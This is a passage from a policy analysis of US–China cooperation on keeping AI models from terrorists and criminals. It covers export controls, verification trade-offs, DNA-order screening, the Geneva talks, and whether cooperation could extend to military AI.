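The draft exempts online use and downloads, the two easiest ways for a foreign attacker to get a Chinese model. It is much stricter about China's own secrets and would ban exports of models trained on the country's most sensitive data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) presents the whole revision as a way to stop core technologies from leaving the country. It is unclear whether officials would apply the ban on malicious-code technology to a general model that happens to write malicious code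 well, or license it automatically. That choice would matter more to attackers than the rest of the draft.

Public consultation closed on 15 November, and there is no public report of a final rule. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the outflow of open models, though it was not doing so. Under the interim rules, companies have to register certain technology transfers before they export, and a government can stop an open-weight model only before it is published. Beijing therefore seems to be building the means to withhold future models, which weakens the skeptics' case a little. It is less clear that Beijing will use them against misuse. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that Chinese companies have warned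 regulators that tighter controls would limit the adoption of their models abroad.

### What cooperation would add to American restrictions

The US government can restrict American models without China's agreement. A weekly trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen reported that the Commerce Department barred foreign users from two AI models in June 2026, and that by early July it had withdrawn its order on Anthropic's models. Companies can also limit access, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

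If the United States acts alone, its restriction protects against attackers who can run open-weight models only until those models catch up. With a lag of six to seven months, an attacker could download in October or November roughly the cyber ability that an American company withheld in April.

Cooperation could lengthen the delay. If Chinese laboratories tested models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, and held back those that failed, attackers would have to wait for a developer elsewhere to catch up. The length of that wait is hard to predict because training becomes cheaper each year, American companies also publish some models, and neither government can bind a laboratory in a third country. Skeptics can fairly object that this would only postpone the problem, but the same is true of American restrictions on American models, and Chinese restraint would add to the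 delay just when those restrictions stop working.

### When better checking exposes more secrets

Each government would want to know that the other was holding its laboratories to the agreement. Mark Daley, a Canadian computer scientist writing for the security website War on the Rocks, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. He starts with the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections offered reassurance, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

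Daley then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, a monitor might ask how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and what they are working on. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Better analysis increases the risk, because an adversary could combine a series of harmless-looking reports with satellite images and hiring records to work out a laboratory's schedule.

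These difficulties make each other worse. A government that fears spying gives the monitor less data. The other side then has more doubts, and the agreement's opponents in that country use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley thinks monitoring systems could slow this cycle, but not end it, if they separated the answer about compliance from everything else they could reveal and let the inspected country audit what they collected. Daley writes that whether this would hold up against a hostile state's intelligence services "remains conjecture".

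This is a serious objection to limits on training, but the measures Chan proposes against non-state actors mostly concern what a finished model will do for its users. Anyone can test that once the model is public, so open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to inspect. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro without access to a Chinese data center. It also assessed GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, which it judged "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian similarly observes that training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips, while testing its safety takes far fewer resources.

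If American testers find that a newly published Chinese model gives detailed help with a pathogen, they can complain, but attackers may already have the model. Daley gives a similar warning about forbidden training runs, saying that a system that detects one only after others have copied the model "provides information, not a warning". To test earlier, the testers would need access to unreleased models, which raises Daley's trade-off again. Neither government could check whether the other had shared everything it knew about attackers, because outsiders cannot see which reports a government has held back.

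### Policing companies at home

Supporters can reply that an agreement against non-state actors needs much less checking than an arms treaty, because each government would police companies on its own territory without having to inspect the other's. Lamberth and Scharre themselves cite an informal arrangement of this kind, the Missile Technology Control Regime, in which governments limit their own exports of certain missiles. They consider it a success although it is not legally binding, and they note that the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions work without formal inspections.

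The incentive to cheat is also different. A government that hides missiles gains a military advantage, whereas one that lets a terrorist learn to make a pathogen gains nothing from the attack. It might gain commercially, if its companies can release models faster and with less testing than their rivals. Violations would therefore probably consist of lax enforcement, which outsiders can expose by testing published models, though only after their release. Repeated exposure might embarrass a government into testing the next model more strictly.

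Partial measures can also work at points that have little to do with models. An attacker who has used a model to learn how to make a virus may still need to order DNA. Companies that make DNA on request can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check the customer's identity. Either government can require this screening at home, and it works the same way whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. Attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, another case of safety arbitrage, but each refusal delays them, and each order leaves a record that police can follow.

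Screening of this kind helps most in biology, where an attack needs physical materials and where Chan sees the greatest danger. Governments can still control the explosives that drones carry, though not the drones themselves. A cyberattack needs nothing that a supplier could refuse to ship, so defense depends mainly on how many months defenders have to fix their software before attackers can download a capable model.

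## Whether China negotiates in good faith, and whether talks could extend to military AI

A government that can police its companies may still choose not to, or may join talks to gain something else. Skeptics who doubt Beijing's intentions draw much of their evidence from earlier attempts to discuss military AI. That evidence also bears on the extension premise, the idea that success against terrorists and criminals would lead to cooperation on AI in the two countries' own forces.

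### The PLA's refusals

Allen was once director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he disclosed that while he worked at the Pentagon, it twice asked China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to discuss ways of reducing AI risk. Both times the PLA refused to allow the topic on the agenda.

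Allen wanted talks on military AI because of the danger of accidents. If a Chinese early-warning system wrongly reported an American surprise attack, China might retaliate. Some Chinese officers publicly expressed similar concerns. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, wrote in The New York Times in 2020 that the two sides would almost certainly need more rules, including on AI. Allen thinks Beijing calls for dialogue because doing so improves its reputation, but has little incentive to hold one because the Pentagon already publishes a good deal about its own safeguards.

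He sees the same gap between words and actions at the United Nations. In position papers from 2016 and 2018, China supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Meanwhile, Chinese companies, some controlled by the military, were building and exporting weapons they advertised as having lethal autonomous capabilities. Strictly read, China's position allows building these weapons, but exporting them is harder to defend because foreign customers presumably buy weapons to use them.

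Allen also argues that Chinese diplomats can't settle these questions for the PLA. The Foreign Ministry belongs to the government and the PLA to the Communist Party, and although Xi leads both, the ministry cannot easily speak with authority for the military. This is a serious obstacle to any agreement on military AI. It matters much less for keeping AI models from terrorists, because civilian ministries regulate the companies that make the models. The PLA's refusals are therefore better evidence that talks won't extend to military AI than that China is insincere about non-state actors. Allen still thinks talks on military AI are worth pursuing.

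### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired for China, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese summary.

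The United States and China wanted different things from the Geneva talks. Before the meeting, a US official told reporters that Washington hoped to explore whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries", according to a Reuters report in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Beijing seems to have treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. It also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese said they had objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The two governments issued no joint statement.

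McGuire, who worked on the policy at the time, writes that Washington sent leading technical experts to the talks while Beijing sent diplomats. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* makes the same complaint about the Chinese team. Diplomats led that team, but the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also lists China's science and industry ministries, its internet regulator and its main planning agency. The list doesn't show how much technical expertise those agencies' officials had, or whether they spoke. The statement names no military body on either side.

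The Geneva dialogue may also have achieved more than McGuire's account suggests. aisafetychina credits it with producing the two presidents' agreement on nuclear weapons six months later.

### China's record and the charge of cheating

McGuire sees China's conduct in Geneva as part of a longer refusal to accept substantive arms control with the United States. He writes that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He also says China has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make, but gives no examples. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who favor talks, give one in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They say Beijing complied poorly with a 2015 agreement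 in which both governments promised not to hack companies for commercial gain.

The National Institute for Public Policy published a harsher charge in July 2026. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI arms control because "Beijing intends to cheat". They expect American law to make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies don't. And since China is behind, it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They point out that in July 2025 China's premier proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, and that in November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. (By their own account, Claude also wrote most of the section of their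 paper in which this appears.)

The espionage shows that Beijing exploits AI against the United States, and presumably each government does this to the other. It breaks no agreement on AI, so it is little evidence of whether China would keep one. The rest of the case that China negotiates in bad faith depends mainly on trade disputes and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties.

McGuire expects China to refuse meaningful limits, whereas Dodge and Hochberg expect it to welcome them and then ignore them. A government that planned to cheat might readily sign nonbinding declarations, but China declined to endorse two on military AI, in 2024 and 2026. This fits McGuire's account better, though nonbinding declarations would also have done less than binding limits to slow American forces, so a government planning to cheat would have gained less by signing them.

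Cooperation against the drug trade may be a closer parallel to keeping AI weapons from non-state actors than any arms treaty, because it involves criminals, dual-use chemicals and companies that each government has to police at home. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives the official Chinese list of results from the September 2026 summit, says the two countries' agencies had jointly solved several cases and arrested dozens of suspects. ABC News reported that the White House also welcomed new Chinese export controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl.

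But in August 2022 Beijing suspended joint work on narcotics, along with several military dialogues, because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. It did not agree to resume them until more than a year later. Beijing can be sincere about a threat and still use cooperation against it as leverage in another dispute. It could interrupt an arrangement on AI misuse in the same way, perhaps during the kind of crisis in which the two governments would most need it.

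### Suspicion on both sides

Supporters of talks point to Chinese concern about AI risks. In February 2026 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank, warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear and biological emergencies, aisafetychina reports. By Allen's reasoning, such statements are weak evidence because they take no resources to make. The Shanghai AI Lab's tests for dangerous abilities are stronger evidence because they require money and skilled staff.

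Chinese writers suspect that Washington uses safety rules to hold China back. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, wrote in February 2026 that the United States uses "the banner of rules" to contain its rivals while avoiding real limits on itself, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A Chinese official who believed this would complain about chip controls in Geneva even if he also feared terrorists. The complaints McGuire describes therefore can't show what motivated them.

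American policy has also given Beijing reasons for doubt. Asked on Fox News in May 2026 about guardrails with China, Trump said they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other", and then added that "we want to have some guardrails". In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the talks were under way while Trump publicly rejected the idea.

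Mike Lyons, an American combat veteran, accepts that Beijing can't be trusted but doesn't think an agreement requires trust. In RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), he cites SALT, the US–Soviet talks of the 1970s on limiting strategic nuclear weapons. Both sides thought having no agreement was more dangerous than an imperfect one, and Lyons considers that enough for an agreement.

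This argument has some historical support. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that the fear of retaliation in kind matters much more than whether an agreement is legally binding.

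That fear deters cheating only if each side can see what the other is doing. Under SALT, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles with their own intelligence services, but software is much harder to monitor this way. Each side must also be willing to answer in kind. Reciprocity could sustain an exchange of information about attackers, because a government that receives no reports can stop sending its own. It would do little to maintain safeguards on AI models, because if Washington answered lax Chinese enforcement by letting American companies drop their safeguards, it would put its own citizens at risk. That same risk, though, gives each government a reason to keep its own safeguards even if the other cheats.

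### Why armies limit some weapons and keep others

Lamberth and Scharre's history also gives the main reason to doubt that talks could extend to military AI. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilizing it seems. Most of the world has given up chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet nuclear disarmament remains out of reach because they give their owners unique political power. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons "that are not especially valuable".

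An army gives up very little by keeping AI tools from terrorists, because it still has its own drones and models. Many officers believe that limits on their own army's AI could mean giving up a great deal. Lamberth and Scharre note that many militaries regard AI as "game-changing" and may be reluctant to restrict it. American forces have already used it in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, according to Stokes and Remler. An agreement on terrorists would show that the two governments can cooperate when neither army has to give up much, but it would be weak evidence of what they would do if one did.

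States sometimes ban weapons before they know how useful they would be, as they did with the use of blinding lasers and the placing of nuclear weapons on the seabed. Lamberth and Scharre think such bans may be easier before militaries depend on the weapon. Militaries probably already depend on AI that helps plan and target strikes, so uses that neither the United States nor China has fielded are better candidates for a ban.

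### Human control of nuclear weapons

The main precedent for an agreement on military AI is a commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such commitment by the two countries' leaders, and Stokes and Remler say it took a year of "grinding diplomacy".

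McGuire calls the statement sensible and important but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one". He sees no other military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The statement also fits Lamberth and Scharre's rule. Neither president is likely to want software to decide on a nuclear strike, so neither gave up much by ruling it out. The nuclear powers still resist wider commitments on AI in nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that in 2025 every nuclear power voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of combining the two.

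The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major military actions does not contradict McGuire's reasoning, because neither side would have to give up much AI. By Bessent's account, the understanding covers conventional forces as well, but a commander who approves a large operation has been involved in it even if software then chooses most of the targets. The Chinese summary is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions.

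Lamberth and Scharre also offer some hope, finding that arms agreements often build on earlier ones. Ancient prohibitions on poison helped lead to the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the campaign against landmines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible. But in these cases the later agreement covered a similar weapon or tactic, which suggests that the nuclear statement is a likelier starting point for limits on military AI than an agreement about terrorists. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes building on the nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and by working out detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

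An agreement about terrorists could still help indirectly if the officials who worked on it together went on to harder subjects. But most of them would not be the officials needed for talks on military AI. The US Treasury leads the current talks, and civilian ministries regulate China's AI companies, so the PLA could stay out of the whole process.

### The February 2026 declaration

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the latest international declaration on military AI, which came out of a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reports differ only on how many other countries did. Reuters, in a report published by Dawn, counted 35 of the 85 countries attending, and the RSIS commentary later that month gave 40. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 because more states joined after the summit, but the United States and China are not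 among them.

The declaration is not legally binding, and its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. China did not endorse the declaration, although the Chinese delegation, led by a Foreign Ministry official, said at the summit that weapons should always remain under human control. Jin says Beijing declined because it found the principles vague and feared they would lock in Western countries' lead while China was catching up. He thinks Washington wanted to protect its own lead and its freedom to deploy new systems. He says both also held back because neither could verify that the other was complying. The Dutch defense minister described much the same problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will restrain themselves less.

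The trend is discouraging for extending talks to military AI. China and the United States both endorsed the first declaration on military AI in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the second in 2024. American willingness has also fallen, which Chinese insincerity can't explain.

### The case for military talks

Contrary to the usual view, Stokes and Remler call military AI the "most tractable" subject for the two governments, because both want to avoid an unintended war. They see misuse of AI as harder to discuss because China's use of AI to track dissidents and mutual distrust over COVID-19 complicate the subject. If they are right, supporters of cooperation need not wait for success against terrorists before raising military AI.

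Stokes and Remler have modest measures in mind. Experts would work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and the two militaries would discuss what to do if an AI system launched a cyberattack against the wrong target or one country's drone ship hit the other's. Lamberth and Scharre likewise suggest an agreement on incidents involving uncrewed vessels, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Such rules are compatible with the skeptics' view of military value because they would leave both sides' weapons in place. Stokes and Remler accept that, at best, talks could keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop one from getting worse.

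The September 2026 summit made some progress in that direction. According to the Chinese text, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Their officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American summary, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), says they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese defense ministry's account, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), stresses avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation.

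This is the direct contact between the Pentagon and the PLA that Allen said diplomats could not replace. Neither summary mentions AI or says the memorandum is ready. A general crisis line would still be useful if an AI system caused an accident, but there is no public sign that the PLA has agreed to discuss AI, which it refused to do in Allen's time.

### R Street's advice to talk but sign nothing

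R Street welcomes talks but warns that they can drift into binding limits, which hurt whichever side honors them. It gives two examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and began to build without restriction, after other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street thinks an AI agreement could end either way, since a research program that breaks it may look just like one that complies.

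The second example is weaker than it looks. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his officials saw little military use for them, so the treaty required the United States to give up little that it still wanted. The Soviet violation was still dangerous, but the United States could not have prevented it by refusing to sign.

R Street does want the US and China to set up crisis channels, adopt voluntary norms and work toward a common view of AI-enabled military systems. It cites as a model the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the US and the Soviet Union created by signing an agreement in 1963. R Street's advice not to sign anything is therefore broader than its argument, which is about binding limits. The planned military memorandum would also be signed, but it would commit the two governments to communicate without limiting any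 weapons.

Most of what Chan proposes would also pass R Street's test, because the guidelines would be nonbinding and the emergency line would not limit anyone's AI. An enforceable agreement to hold back dangerous open-weight models would fail it. R Street fears that if Washington restrains American companies, foreign competitors will use the time to catch up.
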